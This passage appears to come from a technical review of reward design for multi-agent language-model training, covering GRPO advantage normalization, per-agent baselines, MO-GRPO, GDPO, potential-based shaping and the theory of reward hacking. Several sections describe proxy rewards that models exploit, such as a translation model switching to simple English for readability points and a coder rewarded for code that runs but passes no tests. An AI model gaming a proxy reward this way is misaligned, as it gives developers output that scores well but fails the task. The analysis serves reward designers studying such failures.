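The team reward cancels when the group mean is subtracted, because it adds the same number to every score in the group. For the same reason, it does not change the group's standard deviation or which candidate scores highest. Changing the mixing coefficient from 1 to 100 would therefore leave every update the same, and the agents would train only on their local scores.

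If each agent were trained on its local scores alone, a teammate's mistake could no longer count against sound work. For example, if two of the coder's four first drafts are sound and score 1.0 locally, and the two faulty ones score 0.2, the sound drafts each get an advantage of +1 and the faulty ones −1, whatever the tester does later. But the team's result could no longer correct a misleading local score, such as full marks for a trivial test.

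Alternatively, the training program could compute the team reward separately for each candidate, from the state of the work at that turn. It would run each of the coder's four programs on the reference tests, and the coder's total would be the $1.8p + 0.1b + 0.1u$ worked out earlier, with the pass rate $p$ counted twice. This would not help the tester, because its four candidate tests all accompany the same program. That program's pass rate on the reference tests is the same for all four candidates, so the team reward still cancels.

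The tester therefore trains on its local score alone in both cases, so rescaling its printed weights of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.80 to sum to 1 has no effect on training. Dividing all three by 1.80 shrinks every reward in the group by the same factor, which normalization cancels, so the advantages and the choice of the best candidate stay the same. However, whether the bug-catching component counts at all does matter.

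Rewarding the tester for how its test affected the final program would require playing out the rest of the attempt separately for each candidate. With two agents and four turns, that could add 112 outputs per problem to the original 32. Zhao and colleagues count only $K$ outputs per agent and turn in their analysis of computing requirements, so they probably did not do this.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that the team reward did differ between candidates, at least in the puzzles. The experiment used a simplified reward, in which the local score checks only the format. If all candidates had received the same team reward, they could have learned only format. Yet the 8-billion-parameter team solved 93 per cent of Sokoban puzzles after this training, compared with 16 per cent before it, and better formatting is unlikely to explain such a rise. In a puzzle, a program can easily run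 each candidate's moves in a simulator and check the result. For code and mathematics, the paper does not make clear whether the team reward differed between candidates. Since $\alpha$ may have no effect, it would help to check the team-reward term in the training code before tuning it.

### Written weights and effective weights

Terms that are equal across a group are an extreme case of the earlier point that a component's influence depends on both its weight and its variation within the group. For rewards made of weighted components, the GRPO advantage of candidate $k$ equals

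$$A_k = \sum_j \frac{c_j\,\sigma_j}{\sigma}\; z_{j,k}$$

Here $c_j$ is the written weight of component $j$, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that component within the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total reward. The last factor, $z_{j,k}$, is the number of standard deviations by which candidate $k$ lies above or below the group's mean on component $j$. The effective weight is $c_j\sigma_j/\sigma$, and it changes from group to group even though $c_j$ is fixed. (Zhao and colleagues do not define the divisor in their formula, but they state that they use GRPO's advantage estimate, which divides by the standard deviation.)

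The mathematics reasoner has a weight of 0.8 on a correct answer and 0.2 on format. Suppose it writes four answers that are all wrong, and the third is also badly formatted. The local scores are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.087. The advantages are

$$+0.58,\quad +0.58,\quad -1.73,\quad +0.58$$

These advantages are as large as those in a group where three answers are right and one is wrong. They would be the same if format had a weight of 0.01 or 0.9, because any positive weight cancels in the division. Correctness does not vary in this group, so only format affects the advantages, and the update makes three wrong answers more likely.

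The same thing happens when all four answers are right but one breaks the required layout. The scores are 1, 1, 0.8 and 1, and the advantages are again +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and +0.58. The correct answer with the wrong layout gets a more negative advantage than most wrong answers in other groups.

The written weights affect the advantages when both components vary. If the first answer is right, the other three are wrong, and only the third is badly formatted, the scores are 1, 0.2, 0 and 0.2. The advantages are +1.69, −0.39, −0.91 and −0.39. On each component, one answer differs from the other three, so the components have equal spreads and correctness has four times as much influence as format, as the designer intended.

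Groups in which correctness does not vary are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, about two-thirds of its groups of four contain no correct answer. In those groups, the model learns only from the format check. This can be useful early in training, but later, occasional formatting errors produce updates as strong as those for solving the problem.

Components that vary little can also lose influence. Zhao and colleagues tested Sudoku on a 16-cell grid, where the reasoner's progress component has a weight of 0.8 and the check for duplicate digits has 0.1. Suppose the reasoner returns four partial solutions, all in the right format.

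| Candidate | Cells filled | Duplicate digit? | Local score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | yes | 0.40 | −1 |
| B | 5 | no | 0.45 | +1 |
| C | 5 | no | 0.45 | +1 |
| D | 4 | no | 0.40 | −1 |

Progress has a standard deviation of 0.044, because one cell is worth a sixteenth of the scale. The duplicate check has a standard deviation of 0.43. Multiplying by their weights of 0.8 and 0.1 gives 0.035 for progress and 0.043 for the check, so the check has slightly more influence despite having an eighth of the weight.

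Dividing by the standard deviation also hides the size of an improvement. Suppose four programs compile and run, and three pass half of the tests. The fourth has an advantage of +1.73 whether it passes 60 per cent of the tests or all of them. Without the division, its advantage would be five times as large if it passed all the tests as if it passed 60 per cent. The all-wrong mathematics group would also matter less, with advantages of 0.05 and −0.15 compared with +0.65 for the correct answer in the mixed group. But dropping the division does not change the balance between components inside a group, so the duplicate check would still outweigh progress in the Sudoku example.

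### Agents that share a baseline

AT-GRPO gives each role its own groups, so it does not matter that one role usually scores higher than the other. It would matter if the roles shared a mean and standard deviation. Suppose two programs score 0.9 and 0.7, while two tests score 0.3 and 0.1. In a common pool, the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, so the worse program receives a positive advantage and the better test a negative one. With separate groups, the better output in each pair receives +1 and the worse one −1.

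A milder form of this problem arises even when all agents receive the same team reward. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which some agents act more often than others. In one team, which answers questions by searching, a verifier decides whether the team has enough information, a search agent writes queries, and an answer agent writes the reply. Every output in an attempt receives the attempt's reward, and GRPO compares that reward with the mean reward over all attempts at the question.

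In three of five such attempts, the team answers correctly without searching. In the fourth it searches once and answers correctly, and in the fifth it searches three times and answers wrongly. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the query in the fourth attempt gets an advantage of +0.5 and the three in the fifth get −2 each. The average over all four queries is about −1.4, so training strongly lowers the probability of the search agent's outputs simply because the agent was active mainly in the failed attempt.

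Such an offset is harmless on average over many samples, since a model cannot make all of its possible outputs less likely at once. In a small batch, though, it makes the updates larger and noisier. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of agent $k$'s gradient contains the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all attempts, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the same quantities over agent $k$'s own outputs. The factor is about 3 for the search agent in the example. The full expression also has a correction term, which they describe as usually much smaller.

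Their remedy, also called Dr. MAS, replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, which makes the factor equal to 1. In these statistics, an attempt counts once for each time the agent acted in it. In the example, the search agent's four queries have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful query now gets +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so the average is zero. The change also loses some information. If every query had come from a failed attempt, all would have zero advantage, even though attempts without a search did better.

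Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on the search team and on a mathematics team of a solver and a verifier. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 16 answers per question, first with plain GRPO and then with Dr. MAS.

| Team | One shared model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 56.8 → 59.0 | 57.5 → 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion parameters | 57.8 → 62.3 | 58.1 → 60.7 |
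| Search, 3 billion parameters | 34.8 → 36.7 | 34.5 → 36.9 |
| Search, 7 billion parameters | 41.5 → 42.5 | 28.0 → 43.8 |

The paper's headline gains of 5.6 per cent in mathematics and 15.2 per cent in search are relative, and correspond to about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the gain in search comes from the 7-billion-parameter team with separate models, where plain GRPO failed. The search agent's gradient norm, a measure of the size of its updates, rose above 80 and then became undefined, and the team stopped calling that agent. In the other three search settings, the average gain was about 1.8 points. Dr. MAS therefore seems most useful as protection against occasional collapse, and otherwise brings a modest benefit.

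In the setting that collapsed, Feng and colleagues also tested each half of the correction separately. Accuracy rose from 28.0 per cent to 39.1 with each agent's own mean, to 42.9 with its own standard deviation, and to 43.8 with both. The differences in spread between agents apparently reduced accuracy more than the differences in their averages.

Dr. MAS runs complete attempts, without the branching that AT-GRPO uses, and pools all of an agent's outputs for a question, including those from different turns. As a result, it compares outputs written in response to different prompts. Feng and colleagues compared their results for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters with the published results for AT-GRPO. With a shared model, Dr. MAS scored higher on all three sets of mathematics problems, for example by 54.8 to 50.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. With separate models, AT-GRPO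 scored much higher on AIME 2024 (57.0 against 44.6 per cent) and slightly lower on the other two. The two groups trained on different problems and measured accuracy differently, and Feng and colleagues caution that the comparison is not like for like.

Each agent in these experiments received only the team's reward, apart from a small penalty for invalid actions. Giving each agent its own baseline keeps the updates stable but, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, does not show which agents contributed to the result. It also does not change the balance between the components of an agent's score.

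### Normalizing each component before adding

One component of a weighted score can outweigh the others during training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained single models to translate from English into Japanese with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more between outputs, so it dominated the advantages. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in simple English instead of Japanese. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate judge model preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6 per cent of the time.

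Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each component within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_k = \sum_j \frac{s_{j,k} - \text{mean}(s_j)}{\text{std}(s_j)}$$

Every varying component now has the same spread, whatever its original scale. The Llama model trained this way improved slightly on both scores, to 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability. The judge preferred it to the untrained model 68.8 per cent of the time.

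Translation from English into Chinese gave a similar result. The untrained Llama model failed to answer in Chinese 14.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent after training with GRPO and 5.6 per cent with MO-GRPO. A version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation did no better than the original, at 70.7 per cent, as expected from the effective weights. Ichihara and colleagues also tried adding a large penalty for output that is not in Chinese. This cut the failure rate to 1.2 per cent for GRPO and 0.6 per cent for MO-GRPO, removing most of the difference between the methods. A well-designed reward can thus achieve much of what better normalization does, provided that the designer has noticed the loophole.

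They also tried a simpler method, measuring each reward's mean and standard deviation once on older translation data and keeping those values fixed during training. This worked almost as well as MO-GRPO, which suggests that the benefit comes from putting the rewards on a reasonable common scale. But the statistics differed between kinds of text, and fixed values from the wrong data made training unstable. A designer of local scores could similarly measure how much each component varies in a sample of outputs before choosing the weights.

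MO-GRPO gives all components equal influence, so it does not suit a local score that deliberately puts 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on format. Ichihara and colleagues mention a weighted version but did not test it. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, which multiplies each normalized component by its weight, adds the products, and then normalizes the sums across the whole batch of questions. This last step keeps the updates from growing as the designer adds components. Without it, training sometimes failed to converge.

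The two groups of mathematics answers from before show how the methods differ. The third answer is the badly formatted one in both groups.

| Method | All four answers wrong | First answer right, the rest wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the weighted sum | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 | +1.69, −0.39, −0.91, −0.39 |
| MO-GRPO, equal influence | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 | +2.31, 0, −2.31, 0 |
| GDPO with weights 0.8 and 0.2, before the batch step | +0.12, +0.12, −0.35, +0.12 | +1.50, −0.35, −0.81, −0.35 |

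GDPO keeps the format signal in the all-wrong group but makes it only a fifth as strong. The batch step preserves this difference because it divides both groups by the same number. MO-GRPO leaves the all-wrong group unchanged. In the mixed group, it treats a wrong answer in the right format as neutral.

Liu, Dong and colleagues developed GDPO to address a different fault in GRPO. With two equally weighted yes-or-no components and two outputs, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 whether the totals are 0 and 2 or 0 and 1. GDPO gives −2 and +2 when the totals are 0 and 2, because one output is better on both components. But GDPO gives no signal when three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, because the two normalized components are exact opposites and add up to zero. GRPO gives no signal here either, since all the totals are 1. The paper mistakenly uses this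 case as an example where GDPO would give non-zero advantages.

### Experiments with GDPO

The tests compared GDPO with GRPO on single models. In the first test, Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the right format. Averaged over five training runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correct format, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 for GRPO. GDPO's gains over GRPO were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points.

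GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3 per cent accuracy in the same test of the smaller model, but it never produced the correct format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division, groups in which only the format varied plausibly had too little influence. The division inflates a small format weight, but the model may need it to learn the format at all, so a designer should check the effect on each component before removing it.

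The mathematics test rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8 per cent on AIME problems, but 91.5 per cent of its answers exceeded the limit. Training with GDPO cut that share to 6.5 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4 per cent. Training with GRPO cut it to 10.8 per cent, but accuracy fell to 23.1 per cent.

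The experiment most relevant to fixed weights varied the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. For a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points under either method. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the two goals differing in difficulty. Keeping an answer short is easy, and the smaller model learned it within about 100 of its 500 training steps. An easy component can reach its maximum under a wide range of weights, and once its score stops varying, its weight no longer matters. Valid format in AT-GRPO is probably also an easy component, so changing its weight from 0.1 to 0.2 may have little effect on the trained model.

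Changing the reward itself had more effect. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the GDPO-trained model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above its 55.4 per cent before training, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With the same reward, the GRPO-trained model reached 53.3 per cent accuracy, and 29.2 per cent of its answers were too long.

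A coding experiment used two rewards similar to those of AT-GRPO's coder, one for the share of tests passed and one for running without errors. It added a third for correct programs of limited length. Here GDPO did not improve the main result. On CodeContests, both methods passed 65.6 per cent of tests, but GDPO produced fewer programs with errors (2.5 against 3.9 per cent) and fewer overlong answers (15.8 against 19.3 per cent).

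Other researchers have started to use the method. *APE* (2026) describes a system that improves image prompts and switches from GRPO to GDPO when it has several rewards. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) trains a search agent on a weighted sum of normalized rewards.

### What normalization would change in AT-GRPO

Neither MO-GRPO nor GDPO has been tested here on a team with a different local score for each role, but the same calculation applies directly. The training program would keep the component scores separate until it had compared them within each agent's group, which takes little extra computation. Groups of four are small for estimating a standard deviation, but Ichihara and colleagues found that MO-GRPO worked about equally well with two, four or six samples.

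If the program computes the team reward separately for each candidate, the coder's pass rate still counts twice. Both copies have the same normalized value, so their combined weight is 1.8 at $\alpha = 1$, compared with 0.1 each for compiling and running.

Normalizing each component can also magnify trivial differences. If three programs pass 50 per cent of the tests and the fourth passes 51, the fourth receives the full +1.73 on that component. In plain GRPO, a large difference on another component would have outweighed this one.

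A designer who adopts GDPO also has to decide which scores to use when choosing the candidate the team continues from. Normalizing the components separately can change the order of the candidates, while dividing the total reward by a single number never does. In the Sudoku example, GDPO with the written weights of 0.8 and 0.1 gives candidate A about +0.96 before the batch step, candidates B and C +0.06, and candidate D −1.07. Candidate A filled the most cells, but its grid is invalid because it has a duplicate digit. The team would continue from B or C under the original score, but from A under the normalized score. The designer could avoid this by using the normalized scores for the update and the original scores to choose the candidate, or by giving the duplicate check a larger weight.

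## When a higher local score means a better team result

A local score can have well-balanced components and still favor outputs that make the team's result worse. Researchers studied this problem in large systems of simple learning agents long before language models worked in teams. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert distinguish between the private utility, which is the reward each agent learns from, and the world utility, which the designer wants to maximize. In a language-model team, the world utility is the team reward. Tumer and Wolpert look for two properties in a private utility.

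A system is factored if each agent's own reward ranks its actions in the same order as the team reward does, whatever the other agents are doing. In a factored system, an agent that changes its action can raise its own reward only by raising the team's. Learnability measures how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own action compared with the other agents' actions.

Giving every agent the team reward makes a system factored, because each agent's score then ranks outcomes the same way the team reward does. But learnability is poor, and it gets worse as the team grows. If the team's result is the sum of equally variable, independent contributions, each agent accounts for half of the variance in a team of two and a hundredth in a team of 100. A local score computed only from an agent's own output is highly learnable, but it may not be factored.

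### Why the two properties conflict

In this example, one coding agent writes a helper function and another writes the main function that uses it. The helper can return its result as a list or a string, and the program works only if the main function expects the same format. The table gives the share of tests passed.

| | Main function expects a list | Main function expects a string |
|---|---|---|
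| Helper returns a list | 1.0 | 0 |
| Helper returns a string | 0 | 0.7 |

A score that depends only on the helper's code ranks the two formats the same way in both columns, so it is wrong in at least one. A score that is right in both must also depend on the main function, which makes it vary with the teammate's choices. Designers add local scores largely to avoid that noise. Tumer and Wolpert state the general result that a factored system usually cannot give every agent a reward that does not depend on the other agents' actions.

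The conflict between the local score and the team result disappears when the better action is the same whatever the teammates do. Code that compiles is almost always better than code that doesn't, so a score for compiling is safe in this respect. A score for the choice of format isn't safe, because the better format depends on what the teammates do.

The table also shows that agents with factored rewards can settle on choices that aren't the best for the team. If both agents use strings, the program passes 70 per cent of the tests, and either agent would break it by switching alone. They would have to switch together to reach 100 per cent. A factored reward ensures only that when no agent can improve its own reward by itself, no single agent can improve the team's result either.

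Tumer and Wolpert tested how much learnability matters in a problem where 100 agents each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, aiming to bring the set's average error close to zero. After 200 steps, agents that received the team reward did worse than a simple search that kept the best set found so far. Agents did better than the search when they received a difference reward, which subtracts from the team reward an estimate of what that reward would have been if the agent had taken its average action. This advantage reached a factor of twenty with 1,000 agents.

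These learners were very simple, and their teams were far larger than a coder-tester pair. In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments with language models, a less noisy signal helped nine models but made no clear difference for three. In a team of two, a misaligned local score may therefore do more harm than the noise it removes.

### Extra rewards that cancel

A designer can give earlier feedback without changing which behavior is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, developed the standard method, potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

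$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards along a path from $s_0$ to $s_T$ add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The starting state is the same for all paths. If the designer gives every final state the same potential, usually zero, the total added reward does not depend on what the agent did, and the best policy stays the best. Otherwise, an attempt that fails close to the goal would receive a larger total bonus than one that fails far from it. With $\gamma < 1$, the total becomes $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the same argument applies when the final potential is zero.

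For example, an agent on a grid might start ten squares from the goal, with the potential set to minus its distance from the goal. The direct route earns +1 ten times. A route that first goes two squares away earns −1 twice and +1 twelve times. Both routes total 10, so the shaping does not penalize a necessary detour.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to such rewards.

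Potential-based shaping also makes the choice of weights matter less, because its terms still cancel when their weights are doubled. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot, potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly, but the results were much less sensitive to the scale of these terms than to the scale of ordinary shaping terms.

### Shaping for several agents

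When agents have different rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for all of them. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can raise its own reward by changing its policy alone. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, even if each agent has its own potential or some have none.

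Because of the same cancellation, shaping changes agent $i$'s total by $-\Phi_i(s_0)$, which depends only on where the attempt starts. The agent's best reply to any fixed behavior of its teammates therefore stays the same. Since an equilibrium consists of policies that are best replies to each other, shaping doesn't change the set of equilibria either.

We cannot tell from this result which equilibrium the agents will reach. In the two-function example, both agents using lists is an equilibrium worth 1.0 and both using strings is one worth 0.7, and shaping keeps both. But shaping changes what the agents try early in training, and Devlin and Kudenko showed in experiments that this can change which equilibrium they reach. A potential that reflects good advice makes the better equilibrium more likely. A potential that is higher for drafts with string output could lead the pair to the worse one,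 where neither agent would gain by switching to lists alone.

### Changing the potential during training

Like a local score, a potential can be a weighted sum of features, and a designer may want to adjust the weights during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the potentials still cancel if the program fixes a state's potential when the agent enters the state, adds that number then, and subtracts the same number when the agent leaves.

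A program that instead recomputes both potentials with the current weights at every step breaks the cancellation. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the amount left over at each state as

$$\gamma^{t+1}\,[\Phi_t(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})]$$

For example, suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and its weight doubles from 1 to 2 while the agent is six squares away. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent enters that square at a weighted potential of −6 and leaves it at −12, so its total score gains an extra 6. If the agent had been nine squares away, it would have gained 9. Doubling the weight therefore rewards the agent for being far from the goal when the weight changes.

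Keddouri and colleagues used a small language model to translate an operator's instructions into five weights, which shaped the rewards of teams of small neural networks in simulated games. The networks learned from thousands of stored episodes, many with rewards based on old weights. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the team succeeded 74.4 per cent of the time without shaping and 15.2 per cent with frequently changing weights. The shaping rewards were only about 5 per cent as large as the team reward, so their size does not explain the drop. Smoothing the weight changes raised success to 86.7 per cent.

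In a foraging task, smoothed shaping raised the team's success rate from 0.1 per cent without shaping to 95.9 per cent. The danger that shaping will make results worse therefore seems greatest for a team that already works fairly well.

AT-GRPO collects new outputs for every update, so stored rewards from old weights would not affect it. Changing the weights only between attempts would also preserve the cancellation within each attempt.

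### The distance check in AT-GRPO

Zhao and colleagues use the language of potentials for the tool agents in Plan-Path and Sokoban. In Plan-Path, the potential $\phi_t$ is minus the distance to the goal after turn $t$, ignoring walls. But the component score is not a difference of potentials. It is 1 if the potential did not fall during the turn and 0 if it did:

$$s_t = \mathbf{1}\{\phi_t \ge \phi_{t-1}\}$$

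Scores from this yes-or-no check do not cancel along a path. A step away from the goal scores 0 instead of −1, so it does not offset the point earned by returning. With one step per turn, the straight route of ten squares earns 10 points, and the route that first goes two squares away earns 12. An agent that does not move also scores 1 each turn.

Replacing the check with the exact difference would not by itself restore the guarantee. Potential-based shaping is safe only if the algorithm adds up the rewards from the rest of the attempt. AT-GRPO compares candidates in Plan-Path on the reward for the current turn alone, so it leaves out the later terms that would cancel a misleading step. Because all the candidates start from the same state, the difference would favor whichever one ends the turn nearest to the goal.

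### The proof for choosing the best candidate

Zhao and colleagues defend judging one turn at a time with the proof mentioned earlier, that continuing from the best candidate is optimal. It uses the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and every later decision is perfect. The argument has five steps:

1. A policy that always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$ is optimal.
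2. The environment gives each action an immediate verified reward $r(s,a)$.
3. If $r(s,a_1) > r(s,a_2)$, then $Q^*(s,a_1) \ge Q^*(s,a_2)$. This is the paper's assumption.
4. Every action with the highest $r$ therefore has the highest $Q^*$.
5. Always taking an action with the highest $r$ is therefore optimal.

Step 1 is a standard result, but step 4 does not follow from step 3. If the environment gives every action a score of 0.5, no action scores higher than another, so the assumption holds. But every action, including the bad ones, then has the highest score, so by step 4 they would all be optimal.

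The error is in how the proof handles ties. The proof correctly shows that an action better than the chosen one must score at least as high, and therefore exactly the same, because the chosen action has the highest score. The next step, that two actions with the same score must have the same $Q^*$, doesn't follow, because the assumption doesn't cover equal scores. Adding the condition that all top-scoring actions have the same $Q^*$ would repair the proof. Without it, the assumption implies only that at least one top-scoring action is optimal.

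Ties are common in AT-GRPO because many components are yes-or-no checks. In Sokoban, two legal moves that trap no box both earn the planner a full local score of 1.0, even if only one leaves enough time to finish. The algorithm's description gives no rule for breaking such ties.

Assuming that the immediate score is always a reliable guide to the long-run result takes for granted the main thing a defense of short-sighted selection has to establish. The assumption is convincing for a finished program and its test results, but less so for a draft. A draft that passes six of ten tests by the wrong method may be harder to repair than one that passes none because it prints its answers in the wrong format.

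The assumption can hold in that case, but for an unhelpful reason. $Q^*$ is the value of a draft when every later decision is perfect, and a perfect coder could rewrite any draft from scratch. All first drafts would then have the same $Q^*$, so no ranking of them could violate the assumption. But a real coder's chance of success depends on the draft it has to revise.

The proof is also for a single decision-maker with a single reward. In AT-GRPO, each agent has its own reward, so the assumption would have to hold for each reward separately.

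### A detour around a wall

In one Plan-Path case, a higher local score cannot mean a better team result for both agents. The team is ten squares from the goal and executes one move per turn. The correct move leads around a wall and leaves the team 11 squares away, while the wrong move leaves it 9 squares away but in a dead end. Both moves are legal and in the right format, and the mixing coefficient $\alpha$ is 1.

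| | Correct move | Move into the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal afterwards | 11 | 9 |
| Team reward for the turn | 0 | 0.1 |
| Planner's local score | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Planner's total | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Tool agent's local score | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Tool agent's total | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The local scores conflict because only the planner's score accounts for the wall. Training therefore makes the planner more likely to take the detour and the tool agent more likely to propose the dead end.

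Giving the team reward more weight does not help. The tool agent's totals are 0.2 for the correct move and $1.0 + 0.1\alpha$ for the dead end, so a larger $\alpha$ widens the gap. The planner's totals are 1.0 for the correct move and $0.2 + 0.1\alpha$ for the dead end, so the dead end scores higher for the planner too once $\alpha$ exceeds 8. The team reward in Plan-Path measures progress during a single turn, using the same distance that ignores walls, so it favors the dead end just as the tool agent's local score does.

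This exact situation was probably rare in the published experiments. An attempt lasted at most four turns, so a team could reach a goal ten squares away only by executing several moves per turn. If the tool agent's list leads around the wall to the goal within one turn, the team reward and the tool agent's local score are both 1, for a total of 2.0. A route into a dead end always earns less. The conflict can still occur when a turn ends partway around the wall, which is possible because the prompt allows a partial list if the agent is unsure. Zhao and colleagues report that the trained tool agents learned to write standard route-finding algorithms, which compute the whole path and so avoid the problem.

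A designer could remove the conflict by measuring walking distance. Suppose the shortest route around the wall is 14 moves long. The correct move reduces the walking distance to 13, while the move into the dead end raises it to 15, because the team has to come back out. If both the team reward and the tool agent's check use this distance, every reward is higher for the detour. The planner's local score already requires a program that finds shortest paths, so the change would take little extra work.

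### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

A local score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimizing a proxy is certain to be safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy gives a higher expected total to one and the true reward gives a higher expected total to the other. If no such pair exists, the proxy and true reward are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy total cannot lower the expected true reward.

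Their main theorem shows that when an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total or both rank all policies in the same order. The same restriction applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

It is not enough for the local score and the team reward to rank individual outputs in the same order, because expected rewards also depend on how far apart the outputs' rewards are. For example, one model used as AT-GRPO's coder might write programs that always run but never pass a test, while another might solve 9 per cent of problems completely and write code that doesn't compile for the rest. With $\alpha = 1$ and the team reward computed from each program, a perfect program earns 2.0 and one that only runs earns 0.2.

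| | Always runs, never passes | Solves 9%, otherwise fails to compile |
|---|---|---|
| Average team reward | 0 | 0.09 |
| Coder's average total | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The coder's reward is higher for the model that solves nothing. A larger $\alpha$ makes such cases rarer but cannot eliminate them. If the second model solves a share $q$ of the problems, it earns $(1+\alpha)q$ on average. The model that solves nothing therefore still earns more whenever $q$ is below $0.2/(1+\alpha)$, which is 1 per cent at $\alpha = 19$.

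The theorem does not strictly apply to a language model, which has far too few parameters to set the probability of every possible text independently. Skalse and colleagues say they have no complete answer for such restricted sets of policies. But even without the theorem, the coder's reward is hackable if a model can behave in the two ways just described.

Potential-based shaping passes the test when its terms cancel, because it then changes every policy's total by the same amount and preserves the ranking of policies exactly. An ordinary component that gives points for formatting changes the ranking, and the reward remains hackable over the set of all policies however small the component's positive weight is.

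#### Weighted sums and single choices

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent has only a finite number of policies, and they do not all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy other than a constant or an exact match. Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and is rewarded with the total value of the rooms it cleans. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen each have a true value of 1, a proxy that values only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that values only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

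The size of the neglected differences also matters. A proxy that values each room at 1 is unhackable if the kitchen is truly worth 2 and the attic and bedroom are worth 1 and 1.5. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though together they are worth only 2.5.

A similar rule applies to single outputs scored with yes-or-no checks. If the main check has more weight than all the others combined, as with 0.8 against 0.1 and 0.1, an output that passes it always scores higher than one that fails it. The rule does not cover components that change in small steps, such as a pass rate, because the bonus for compiling and running can outweigh one more passed test. It also does not cover averages over many problems, as the comparison of the two coders shows.

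#### How much a hackable score can cost

Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as arguably too strict. A hackable reward may not lead to hacking, because training may never reach the harmful policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward from its starting level. Under this definition, a coder that begins by solving 5 per cent of problems and ends up solving none has hacked its reward, but one that improves to 30 per cent has not, even if it also collects points for formatting. A designer could check for the correlation before training by sampling outputs from the untrained team and comparing their local scores with the team's results.

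For a weighted sum, it is also possible to calculate the largest loss that the proxy can hide. Suppose an agent's total contains the team reward with a combined weight of $\alpha + c$, where $c$ is the weight of the same quantity inside the local score. Let the other components have a combined weight of $w$. They can differ by at most $w$ between two policies, so a policy with a higher total can have an average team reward that is lower by at most

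$$\frac{w}{\alpha + c}$$

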